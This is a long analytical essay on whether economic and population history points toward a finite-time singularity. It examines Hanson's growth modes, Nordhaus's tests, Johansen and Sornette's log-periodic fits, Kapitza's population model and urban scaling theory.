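In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits two million years of world product with three exponential "growth modes". Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast for long, and in Hanson's model it has not yet finished moving from farming to industry. His data may also exaggerate the speed, because they come from a series to which the economist Brad De Long added an extra fourfold growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because he cannot measure similar improvements in earlier centuries.

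Hanson found that farming substituted for hunting, so the faster mode took over abruptly once it was large enough. Industry complemented farming, so the slower sector held the faster one back for a while and made the transition smoother. Both transitions were short compared with the eras before them. In Roodman's figures, the doubling time of output drops from about 15,000 years before 5000 BCE to about 1,000 years after 4000 BCE. That drop is very quick next to a hunting-era doubling, although the ancient figures are hardly precise enough to date it exactly. The doubling time then falls from about 370 years in 1500–1700 to 33 years in 1870–1913 and 15 years in 1950–1973, so the industrial transition took perhaps two and a half centuries, less than a third of one farming-era doubling.

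Each growth mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson concludes that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. If growth sped up a hundredfold again, the current doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to about 23 days.

"Weakly" is the right word, because the pattern rests on two transitions and nothing in the fit explains what would cause a third. A combination of three exponentials has no critical time, since its growth rate can never exceed that of its fastest part. A blow-up would require the transitions to continue forever. If every mode lasted for about eight doublings and each was a hundred times faster than the last, all the future modes together would take about 1% as long as the present one, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Roodman makes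 the same observation about a cascade of revolutions.

The two readings differ most in their forecasts for the next few decades. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in modes, it should be slower than a hyperbola predicts while the current mode lasts, followed perhaps by a sudden change to a much faster mode. The steady growth since 1990 therefore counts against Roodman's equation but not against Hanson's. However, a theory that allows steady growth for an unknown time and then a jump is compatible with almost anything that could happen this century.

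### One acceleration or many

Both fits rely on figures that may contain very little information. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence on growth before the modern era, including archaeological data that economists had not used. He found very little support for the claim, which Kremer had made for population, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but the evidence fits a single transition at least as well as it fits hyperbolic growth throughout the period.

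Part of Garfinkel's case is about where the numbers come from. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman takes his estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE from the same source as Kremer, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones joked in it that they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

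The income data are even sparser. Before 1500, Roodman has world averages only for the years 1 and 1000, plus an assumed subsistence level at the start. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so his estimate of average income falls slightly over the century of the Black Death, from $551 to $541, although historians think that the survivors in Europe became richer. The GWP series before 1500 therefore mostly repeats the population series and adds little independent evidence.

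Taken at face value, the early figures do not show steady acceleration either. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.13% a year in the last millennium BCE. By the end of that millennium, it was three and a half times as large as in 1000 BCE, so hyperbolic growth would have been faster over the next thousand years. Instead, growth fell to 0.04% a year. Most of the rise in growth rates came between 1700 and 1970, and a curve fitted to the whole record has to follow that rise whatever happened earlier.

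Roodman replied in the discussion below Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had tested the wrong thing, because a blow-up needs only a B above zero, not the strict proportionality of B = 1. This is mathematically correct and weakens Garfinkel's rejection of Kremer's particular version, but it doesn't address the possibility that growth sped up only once. Roodman's statistical test compares his equation with a constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE and decisively rejects the constant rate, which nobody in this debate defends. A model with slow growth, one speed-up and then steady growth would also fit the data better than a constant rate, and would not need any B above zero. Changing all the ancient figures together, as Roodman did to check his result, doesn't test for this either, because the one large acceleration remains in the data.

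Holden Karnofsky uses the accelerating pattern in a wider argument about this century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" and says that he is far from confident. That seems about right for the hyperbola as a description of past growth, but it is not enough to predict the date of a blow-up.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus sets the ancient record aside and asks what would already be visible in modern statistics if information technology were about to make growth accelerate without limit. Such acceleration could happen in two ways.

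One possible route to faster growth works through demand. Computing gets cheaper every year. If people respond by spending a larger share of their income on it, this fast-improving sector makes up more of the economy, and average growth rises towards the sector's own rate. If they spend a smaller share on it, spending shifts towards services such as nursing and haircuts, where productivity hardly rises, and average growth slows. Economists call this second outcome Baumol's cost disease. On balance, American spending has shifted towards services such as health care whose prices rise faster than average, and Nordhaus rejects the demand route. Even a shift towards computing could not have produced a blow-up, because average growth can never exceed the growth of the fastest sector.

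The other route works through supply, and Nordhaus considers its key question to be how easily information can replace conventional inputs. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* quotes the assumptions of a typical simulation. Labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. This means that when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of capital to labour by 1.25%. In the standard formula for such an economy, output is

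Y = [a(AK)^0.2 + (1 − a)L^0.2]^5

where K is capital, A its effectiveness, L labour and a a constant between 0 and 1. As AK grows, the labour term matters less and less, until output is nearly proportional to AK. If people save a fixed share of output, capital then grows at a rate roughly proportional to A. Since A rises by 10% a year, the growth rate itself doubles about every seven years.

This growth is very fast, but it is double exponential, so Nordhaus's "singularity" has no critical time. A blow-up would require A to respond to output as well, as it does in some models where AI replaces researchers.

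The model has consequences that statisticians can measure. Capital takes a growing share of all income, while the share of labour shrinks towards zero. Wages still rise, at exactly four-fifths of the growth rate of output in this version, so wage growth should speed up too. Nordhaus compared six such predictions with mainly American data. They appear in a forum summary of his article, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*

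| Measure | Expected if acceleration is near | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Failed: it has slowed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Passed, but the rise is slow |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | Failed: the fall has slowed |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Failed |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Passed, but the rise is slow |
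| Wage growth | Speeds up | Failed: it has slowed |

Even the two measures that moved toward a singularity would take a long time to reach one. According to the forum summary, the results rule out a singularity before 2100.

That date is less certain than the failures. It comes from extending slow trends a long way, but the trends in Nordhaus's own model are not straight lines: capital's share follows something close to an S-curve, so extending its early, slow part would overstate the wait. The current rate of change is more informative. In the simulation, where effective capital AK grows by 13% a year, capital's share rises from a third by nearly six percentage points in the first decade. The actual share has risen by a few points over several decades. Either effective capital is growing much more slowly than in the simulation, or it replaces labour less easily.

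Nordhaus's tests can detect an acceleration that builds up gradually in the whole economy, but they could miss the start of a sudden shift to one of Hanson's faster growth modes. If a new kind of production started at a thousandth of world output and doubled every 23 days, it would equal the rest of the economy in under eight months, and annual statistics would give almost no warning. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence against a gradual approach to a singularity but provide little evidence about a sudden one.

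### Productivity that rises in equal steps

More recent figures have not clearly changed Nordhaus's first result. United States labour productivity has grown by around 2% a year since 2019, faster than in the 2010s but slower than the nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, a review of Ray Kurzweil's economic forecasts, finds that in the period it covers, the American economy grew by more than 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

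Some economists doubt that productivity growth is even exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two models of total factor productivity across countries and periods. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the usual model, each year's expected gain is proportional to the level already reached. In the other, the expected gain is constant, so the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises. The data favoured constant gains, even when the statistical procedure initially treated them as unlikely. In terms of dA/dt = kA^r, that puts r near 0, far too low for a blow-up.

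Over longer periods, *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) finds that the size of the gains stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and was otherwise roughly constant. This resembles Hanson's picture of rare jumps, except that growth between jumps is linear rather than exponential. It does not rule out a hyperbola for total output, which also depends on how many people work and how much capital they have. But in Roodman's account technology makes growth accelerate, and this evidence suggests that a higher level of technology usually does not even make the next gain larger.

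## Phase transitions: how physicists read a fitted singularity

Roodman treated the infinity in his output equation as a sign of instability. Some physicists read fitted singularities as signs of a phase transition, an abrupt change in the state of a large system, such as iron losing its magnetism when heated. Physics has a well-tested theory of these transitions, and its formulas accurately predict how finite pieces of metal behave even though they go to infinity. How well the theory applies to history depends on how closely historical change resembles these physical transitions.

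### A magnet near its critical temperature

Every iron atom acts as a tiny magnet, and neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, but heat disrupts this alignment. Below the critical temperature, T_c, which is 770 °C for iron, the atoms line up over long distances, so iron can be magnetic without an external magnetic field. Above T_c, in the disordered phase, only small groups line up, and their effects cancel. Temperature is the control parameter, the external condition that drives the transition. The order parameter is the magnetisation, which is zero in the disordered phase and grows from zero as the iron cools below T_c. The state exactly at T_c is called a critical point.

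Other quantities diverge there. The susceptibility χ, which measures how strongly the iron responds to a weak outside magnet, follows a power law:

χ ∝ 1/|T − T_c|^γ

The critical exponent γ is about 1.3 for iron, so halving the distance to T_c makes the response about two and a half times as strong. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, traces such divergences to the correlation length, the distance over which the parts of a system influence each other, which becomes infinite at the transition. When the correlated regions are huge, the details of individual atoms hardly matter, so very different substances share the same exponents. Some magnets, for example, have the same exponents as fluids at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

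In a real piece of iron, the correlation length cannot exceed the size of the piece, so the susceptibility rises to a high, rounded peak instead of to infinity. Physicists can calculate this finite-size rounding. For magnets whose atoms can point in only two directions, doubling every side of the sample makes the peak about four times as high and a third as wide. Yakovenko gives a related example from ferroelectrics, materials that become electrically polarised below a critical temperature. Their response to an electric field diverges at that temperature, so its inverse should fall to zero in a straight line. In measurements of several materials, the line bends away just before reaching zero, much as the inverse of world population has done since 2000.

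### A common critical time near 2052

Johansen and Sornette made the best-known attempt to apply these ideas to history. They used world population from year 0 to 1998, De Long's estimates of world output and six stock indices. The Dow Jones index went back to 1790, the S&P index to 1871, and the four regional and global indices to between 1920 and 1938. All of them had grown faster than exponentially. The simplest curve they fitted with a free critical time was a power law in the time remaining:

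p(t) = a + b(t_c − t)^z

For population this gave t_c = 2078 and z = −1.9, but many other combinations fitted almost as well. To pin down the date, they added a wave:

p(t) = a + b(t_c − t)^z + c(t_c − t)^z cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

The parameter ω sets the spacing of the waves, and φ shifts them in time. The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining before t_c, so each wave is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, λ = e^(2π/ω). Physicists call such waves log-periodic. The best fit for population had ω = 6.3, which makes λ about 2.7. If one crest came 1,000 years before t_c, the next three would come about 370, 137 and 51 years before t_c.

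The supposed cause is discrete scale invariance. A plain power law keeps its shape at any magnification of the time remaining before t_c, while a log-periodic curve does so only at magnifications of λ, λ² and so on. This pattern can arise if a process repeats itself in ever smaller copies. Johansen and Sornette cite as examples the cracking of materials before they break and the formation of black holes. For population, they rely mostly on the general argument that singularities often have such waves. Golosovsky suggests a concrete mechanism, in which each wave is a major technological revolution and growth is a chain of logistic curves. This is historically plausible, but it doesn't explain why the ratio should be 2.7.

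Adding the wave cut the typical error of the population fit from 111 million people to 30 million and moved the date to 2056. A more elaborate version gave 2053 for the Dow Jones. Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and the economy share a critical time of 2052, give or take ten years.

They also had a reason to expect a shared date. Let A be technology and K capital, with a constant population:

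dA/dt = gA^θK^β and dK/dt = sA^(1−α)K^α

where g and s are constants. If capital were fixed, technology would blow up only with θ above 1. When the two grow together, θ + β above 1 is enough, and both diverge at the same moment. With θ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, for example, technology could not blow up by itself but does so with the help of capital.

### Seven adjustable numbers and eighteen data points

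The population formula with the wave has seven adjustable numbers, and the main data set has eighteen points. Johansen and Sornette regard only t_c, z and ω as physically important, since simple algebra gives a, b and c once the others are known, and φ just sets the unit of time. But all seven help the curve fit the data. The cosine goes through about three and a half cycles between year 0 and 1998. The part up to 1500 covers more than one full cycle and contains four data points, for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500.

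The three extra parameters reduce the error more than they normally would if the scatter were purely random. That doesn't establish log-periodicity, because the departures from the plain power law were not random. Population growth had been slowing for three decades, and almost any formula that can curve away from the power law will fit a slowdown better than the power law itself.

Johansen and Sornette tested their date by leaving out recent data, and the results are revealing when put in order.

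| Last year of data | Fitted critical time | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Over thirty years, the time remaining until the predicted blow-up hardly shrank. The quoted error of ten years is roughly half the range from 2043 to 2062. That range leaves out the 2034 result, which they considered discrepant, and a second solution for the main data set at 2079. The data sets also share most of their points, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The fits that end in 1998 and 1999, when extended to late 2026, give between 12 and 18 billion people, depending on the position of the wave. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion.

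The Dow Jones fit is no more reliable. Five solutions met the paper's criteria, with critical times of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067, and the errors of the best two (2053 and 2046) differ only in the fifth decimal place. The value of ω was 6.5, close to the 6.3 for population, but Johansen and Sornette had accepted only values between 4.5 and 9. They expected the index to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned against trusting the curve near its singularity. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, only a few years late, but its growth did not accelerate as predicted. The index rose by about 5% a year between 2000 and May 2024, compared with about 8% in the previous half-century.

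### The slowdown as rounding

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth was already slowing but did not think this counted against their analysis. They wrote that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and that friction and the finite size of a system always round them off. They compared the process to a coin spinning on a table. The coin's motion speeds up as it settles, and in the ideal equations it would make infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Air and contact with the table stop it first, but its motion does speed up before then. By their data, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the critical time. That gap is 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so the rounding looks minor on that scale.

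However, the 4% depends on where the record starts. The same 80 years are less than 1% of the time since 10,000 BCE and almost a quarter of the time since 1700. The date is also inconsistent if rounding began around 1970, because later data would no longer follow the unrounded formula, and fitting that formula to them would push the critical time too far into the future. Only the data set ending in 1970 avoids this problem, and it gives 2034, the result that Johansen and Sornette set aside.

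Yakovenko builds the rounding into his formula and gets a critical time of 2030. He finds that with a critical time of 2040 or 2050, no amount of his kind of rounding fits the population data after 2000. A date in the 2030s therefore seems more consistent with the rounding argument than 2052. But neither the coin nor the magnet explains why the rounding should begin decades before the critical time rather than years or centuries.

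### Kapitza's minimum response time

Kapitza's 1996 model of world population does offer a reason. Because a hyperbola's doubling time shrinks in step with the time left before t_c, it eventually becomes shorter than human reproduction allows. Kapitza therefore added a minimum response time τ, comparable to a human generation:

dN/dt = C/((t_c − t)² + τ²)

While t_c is much more than τ years away, τ makes little difference and growth is hyperbolic. At t_c the yearly increase reaches its maximum, C/τ², and then it declines. Adding up the yearly increases gives

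N(t) = (C/τ) arccot((t_c − t)/τ)

The function arccot rises from zero to π, so population levels off at πC/τ. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* restates Kapitza's constants as C = 186 billion, τ = 42 years and t_c = 2007, which give a limit of about 14 billion.

The formula gives 8.7 billion people for 2025, about half a billion too many but far closer than von Foerster's 131 billion. Its timing is less accurate. The model's percentage growth rate peaks at only 1.7% in 1989, 26 years after the real peak. The model put the largest yearly increase in 2007, and Yakovenko notes that Kapitza later moved it to 2000, when the real increase was already past its peak. The ceiling is very sensitive to τ. With C unchanged, a response time of 52 years would lower it to 11 billion, and 32 years, the width in Yakovenko's own curve, would raise it to 18 billion.

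Kapitza thought that this internal time scale, rather than a shortage of food or land, would end the growth. He compared the demographic transition to a phase transition because the age distribution, fairly stable for most of history, changes quickly from mostly young to much older. This is more specific than saying that something important will happen at t_c. But his equation contains no ages, births or deaths, so the model doesn't calculate the change he calls a phase transition. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* also objects that the theory has no control parameters, internal or external.

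His constants also define a "coherent population unit" of about 67,000 people, the square root of C/τ. Golosovsky finds it paradoxical that any connected group of this size should develop into a civilisation of billions. He compares people with beavers, which also live in colonies and reshape their surroundings by building dams, but have not developed into such a civilisation.

### Where the analogy holds

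A physicist can heat iron past T_c, cool it again and repeat the experiment. In Johansen and Sornette's fits, time, which nobody can reverse, takes the place of temperature. Golosovsky suggests total population, population density or surplus product (income above subsistence) as a better control parameter, but doesn't choose between them.

Golosovsky also asks whether the demographic transition is a phase transition or only a crossover. In a crossover, the same influences exist before and after, and their balance shifts gradually. A phase transition produces a new property, the order parameter, which was absent before. He favours a phase transition that took place between 1960 and 1970. In that decade, when there were about 3 billion people, the growth rates of population and surplus product both turned down, and the turn in population growth was sharp. Literacy, urbanisation and the age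 structure were also changing unusually fast.

That coincidence deserves an explanation, but his candidate for the order parameter, the share of Europeans living in the European Union or its predecessors, is weak. He likens the abrupt rise in that share around 1960 to percolation, in which isolated clusters on a grid suddenly join into one connected network. But Europe held only about a fifth of the world's people, and the governments that founded the Common Market in 1957 had their own political reasons. It is also easy to find a social indicator that jumps in the right decade, because there are so many to choose from.

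Shared exponents would be much stronger evidence, since they link magnets to fluids, but the exponents in the published fits differ. The population curve has an exponent of about −1.4 and goes to infinity. The best fit to the logarithm of the Dow Jones has an exponent of +0.39, so only its slope becomes infinite, while the index reaches a finite value of about 80 billion points in 2053.

Johansen and Sornette report exponents near −1 for all six stock indices when they fix t_c in advance and leave out the constant a. But these fits also use the logarithm of each index, so the exponent depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The S&P index rose from about 4.4 in 1871 to 1,450 in 2000. With t_c at 2050, those two values imply an exponent of −1.24, close to the published −1.25. Multiplying the whole index by ten would change the exponent to −0.73 without changing anything about the market. The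 fits also don't match the paper's theory, in which output itself follows a power law. If the logarithm of output follows one instead, output diverges much faster than the coupled equations allow.

Repeatable samples exist only on smaller scales. Engineers can break many pieces of metal and compare predicted failure times with real ones. Financial markets offer a fair number of bubbles, and Johansen and Sornette list more than twenty in Asia and South America that showed log-periodic waves before a crash or a severe correction. But the list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often the same waves appeared and no crash followed. Yakovenko reports that Sornette and Corsi later modelled bubbles using the price of an asset and the money invested in it, with the same pair of equations that Yakovenko uses for population and knowledge. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric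 carbon dioxide growth*, which Sornette co-wrote, applies the same reading to carbon dioxide.

Under the theory of finite-size rounding, a larger human population would have had a sharper peak. Nobody can check this, because the world as a whole is only one sample of one size. The separated continents in Kremer's comparison come closest to samples of different sizes, but they were reconnected centuries before any of them reached the supposed transition.

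Earlier changes of growth regime did not happen near critical times. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, divides the record into three hyperbolic episodes, separated by transitions between 500 BCE and 500 CE and between 1200 and 1400. Those transitions each led from one hyperbola to another, while a third, to an unknown path, began in 1950. Yakovenko's break around 1700 likewise came many centuries before the earlier curve would have diverged. Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree about when the breaks occurred, but on either account growth can change course without a singularity close by.

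### Predictions beyond a change of regime

Physicists expect a system near a critical point to fluctuate more strongly, so Golosovsky proposes looking for larger fluctuations on both sides of the transition, for example in the timing of financial crises. Johansen and Sornette expect nearly the opposite, because in their growth equation the acceleration overwhelms any bounded noise as t_c approaches. They count the shrinking errors of their Dow Jones fit as support. Each expectation is reasonable within its own model, but either larger or smaller fluctuations could then pass as evidence for a phase transition, unless its proponents first say which kind of transition they mean.

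The theory is even less informative about what comes afterwards. Physicists know both phases of iron, but not the phase that would follow a singularity in human growth. Johansen and Sornette consider three possible outcomes, which are a severe recession, a knowledge-based society in balance with nature, and the colonisation of other planets followed by another singularity centuries later. Kobelev and Nugaeva, in *What Future Expects Humanity After the Demographic Transition Time?*, take the term "phase transition" literally. They use the equations biologists use for predators and prey to describe a "new phase of mankind" that may destroy the existing population or coexist with it. Neither paper derives these outcomes from the growth record, which is compatible with all of them.

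Defenders can answer that a model may help date a change even if it doesn't describe what follows. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, argues that a vertical asymptote is a convenient way to represent a change of regime and estimate when it occurs. He adds that such a model can be accurate over a limited interval, as Kapitza's was for population. This is a good defence when the ceiling is very high. In the capped hyperbola with K = 1,000, the critical time was within months of the real break. But population growth left the hyperbola's accelerating path in the 1960s, more than sixty years before von Foerster's date and almost ninety before 2052.

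Kapitza's response time improves on the statement that the model will stop applying, because it indicates roughly when. If people need decades to reproduce, hyperbolic growth has to fail decades before t_c, and it did. But that prediction comes from human biology, not from the theory of critical points. A similar prediction for output or technology would require knowing how quickly the processes behind them can respond.

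## City growth and the need for ever faster innovation

Kapitza's response time limits how fast people can reproduce. A theory of cities addresses a related question, how fast people would have to innovate to keep growth faster than exponential. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) worked out an answer in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* by comparing large cities with small ones. One member of the team, the physicist Geoffrey West, had earlier studied how an animal's metabolism depends on its size. The team concluded that a city growing through innovation heads for a blow-up unless another major innovation averts it, and that these innovations must come at ever shorter intervals.

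### What changes when a city is twice as large

The theory starts from a power law. Let N be a city's population and Y some total for the city, such as its yearly wages or the area of its roads:

Y = Y₀N^b

Y₀ is the same for all cities in a country at a given date, and b is the scaling exponent. When b is 1, a city with twice as many people has twice as much Y. When b is above 1 (superlinear scaling), the larger city has more Y per person, and when b is below 1 (sublinear scaling), it has less. The table gives some measured exponents.

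| Quantity | Exponent b (95% range) | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | +12% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | +9% |
| Housing, US | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | none |
| Electrical cable, Germany | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | −9% |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −15% |

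People in a large city can share infrastructure, so each person needs less of it. They also meet more people, which Bettencourt and colleagues think increases invention and income as well as crime and disease. Walking speed also rises with population N, roughly as N^0.09. Animals show the opposite pattern. Their metabolism scales with body mass to the power of about 3/4, and larger animals have slower heartbeats.

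### Output minus upkeep

To get from this comparison to growth over time, suppose that a city spends its output Y on two things. Supporting each resident costs R a year, and adding a new resident costs E:

Y = RN + E(dN/dt)

Putting the scaling law in place of Y and rearranging gives the growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^b − (R/E)N

For b different from 1, the substitution u = N^(1−b) makes this equation linear. With a starting population of N₀, the solution is

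N(t) = [Y₀/R + (N₀^(1−b) − Y₀/R)e^(−(1−b)Rt/E)]^(1/(1−b))

If b is below 1, the exponential term dies away and population levels off at the ceiling K = (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−b)). Animals grow to their adult size in this way. If b is exactly 1, output and upkeep are both proportional to N, and population grows exponentially at the rate (Y₀ − R)/E. If b is above 1, output outgrows upkeep and population becomes infinite at

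t_c = −E/((b − 1)R) · ln(1 − (R/Y₀)N₀^(1−b))

The blow-up happens only if the city initially produces more than its upkeep, which requires N₀ to be above (R/Y₀)^(1/(b−1)). A smaller city shrinks. (The published paper prints the conditions for blow-up and for collapse the wrong way round, though it later states the first one correctly.)

The term (R/Y₀)N₀^(1−b) is the share of output that goes to upkeep. When that share is small, t_c is close to E/((b − 1)Y₀N₀^(b−1)), the critical time of a plain hyperbola with d = b − 1. In that case, t_c falls as the starting population grows, but only slowly when b is near 1. With b = 1.1, t_c is about a fifth shorter for a city ten times as large.

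Bettencourt and colleagues put E/R at about 20 years, the time a person takes to become productive, and estimate t_c at roughly 50 years for a city of a million. This estimate is consistent with b = 1.1, but their approximation leaves out a factor of R/Y₀. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that upkeep takes only a quarter of the city's output, in which case the city would already be growing by 15% a year. For a city growing by 2% a year, the full formula gives a blow-up in about 250 years. The estimate of "a few decades" therefore applies only to cities growing extraordinarily fast.

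### Resets at shrinking intervals

A city runs short of resources before its population can become infinite. Bettencourt and colleagues expect stagnation and then collapse, unless a major innovation resets the equation and starts a new growth curve from the current population. Each reset starts from a larger population than the last, so the next critical time comes after a shorter interval. West repeated the argument for general readers in his 2017 book *Scale*, comparing the process to jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another, more and more often.

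Resets postpone the infinity but do not remove it. Suppose b = 1.1 and each cycle starts with ten times the population of the one before. The critical times are then 50, 40, 32 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only about 240 years. By then, innovations would have to come infinitely fast. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* uses this result to suggest that astronomers may have found no other civilisations because civilisations fail once the intervals become shorter than the time an innovation takes.

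The main evidence for such cycles is the history of New York City. Its growth rate shows successively shorter periods of faster-than-exponential growth, with brief slowdowns between them, and the critical times of these periods fit the formula with b = 1.09. But at that value, even a hundredfold rise in population shortens the approximate t_c by only about a third, which is hard to detect in one city with a handful of periods. The city also has not kept accelerating. Its population was 7.9 million in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020, although its suburbs grew faster. Bettencourt and colleagues also cite Kremer's work on world population and Kurzweil's waves of technology. The intervals between historical milestones are a separate body of evidence.

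The argument for shrinking intervals also has a gap, because it assumes that E, R and Y₀ stay much the same from one cycle to the next, even though a reset is supposed to change them. An innovation that only made people more productive would raise Y₀ and bring the blow-up closer. The innovations are meant to relieve a shortage of resources, but the equation doesn't include that shortage, so it can't show how long the relief would last.

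The equation also contains no mechanism that produces innovations. At most, it shows how often a city would need them to keep growing along the curve. If growth slows because families have fewer children, as it has worldwide since the 1960s, the city can leave the curve without an innovation or a collapse.

### Does output really scale faster than population?

The blow-up depends on b being above 1. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested this condition in England and Wales by redrawing city boundaries. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added surrounding areas that sent more than a chosen share of their commuters into the city. They varied these thresholds to produce more than 20,000 maps.

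When city boundaries closely matched the visible built-up areas, the exponent was 1.00 for total income (0.99–1.02) and 0.98 for patents (0.84–1.13). Road area, which should have been sublinear, also had an exponent of 1.00. Income stayed close to linear wherever Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries. Patents were less stable, scaling superlinearly across all towns of more than 10,000 people, but among those above 50,000 the data were compatible with an exponent of 1. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls this kind of instability a serious problem, because the exact exponent matters much less than whether it is above or below 1. In the growth equation, an exponent below 1 leads to a ceiling, while one above 1 leads to a blow-up.

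One reply is that a city is a network of interacting people, so its boundary should follow their daily lives. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) bases the theory on social networks, and the 2007 paper had already defined cities as unified labour markets. But when Arcaute and colleagues also tried this kind of boundary, adding every area that sent at least 30% of its commuters to the city, the exponent for income was still only 1.01 (0.99–1.02). They suspect that London, a world city in a fairly small country, distorts the whole urban system, so the result may not carry over to other countries.

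Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, questioned the usual statistical method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of Y and N and gives a village as much weight as a metropolis. In Brazil, half the population lives in 201 of 5,565 municipalities, so the many small places dominate the fit. The method also assumes that cities of all sizes scatter equally around the line. Leitão and colleagues tested five models with different assumptions about the scatter on 15 datasets. Four datasets showed linear scaling, four superlinear and three sublinear, and the other four were inconclusive. For cinema attendance in European cities, the exponent fell from 1.46 with the usual method to 1.00 with a model that fitted better.

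These results weaken the growth argument less than the overall count suggests. Three of the four linear datasets came from Arcaute and colleagues, so they aren't independent confirmation. Economic output in American metropolitan areas had an exponent between 1.11 and 1.14 in all five models. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) also finds that output scales superlinearly across Brazil's largest cities. For England and Wales, *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) also treats income as linear, but reports superlinear scaling for educational groups and some better-paid occupations. Larger cities seem to produce more per person in several countries, but the exponent is not the same everywhere.

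### Many cities at one date, or one city over time

An exponent measured across cities may still be of little use for predicting what happens when one of them grows. Bettencourt said in Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There* that the scaling laws give some suggestion of how "your city will behave as it grows", and the growth equation relies on the same inference from many cities to one. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, tested this inference using wages in 363 American metropolitan areas between 1969 and 2015. They found an exponent of 1.13 ± 0.02 across cities in 2006, but an average exponent of about 4 to 5 when they followed each city over time.

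The larger number can include growth that has nothing to do with city size, so it doesn't show that the benefits of size are four times as strong. If wages rise by 4% a year everywhere while a city's population grows by 1%, its total wages rise by about 5% for each 1% of population growth, even if size makes no difference. Bettencourt and other colleagues made this point in a 2020 reply to earlier critics. Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019), in *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*, tried to remove such outside influences from data on 5,507 Brazilian municipalities. The exponents of individual cities still varied, but among cities that grew fast enough, their average was close to the exponent across cities. Marquis and Barthelemy note that the method worked for economic output but not for the length of water pipes.

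Their evidence on land is harder to dismiss. In each of 19 cities, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population, sometimes with a single change of slope. Comparing the cities with one another gives a lower exponent, about 0.5 to 0.7, which would suggest that cities become denser as they grow. It is lower because the cities differ in density for historical reasons. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) found a similar mismatch in 275 Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016.

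The growth equation depends on how much more a city would produce if people were added and nothing else changed. Neither kind of exponent measures this directly. The figure of 4 to 5 includes economic growth that would have happened anyway, and the figure of 1.13 includes every other difference between large and small cities, such as the better-educated workforces of large ones. Bettencourt and colleagues may be right that size raises output, but the comparison across cities doesn't show that the effect is large or lasting enough to produce a blow-up.

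### Evidence that large cities stop outgrowing small ones

The equation also predicts that large cities should grow faster than small ones in the same country, because when b is above 1, the percentage growth rate, (Y₀N^(b−1) − R)/E, rises with N. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2025) provide data for checking this in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, although that was not their purpose. They used satellite-based population maps of 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and American census records from 1850 to 2020.

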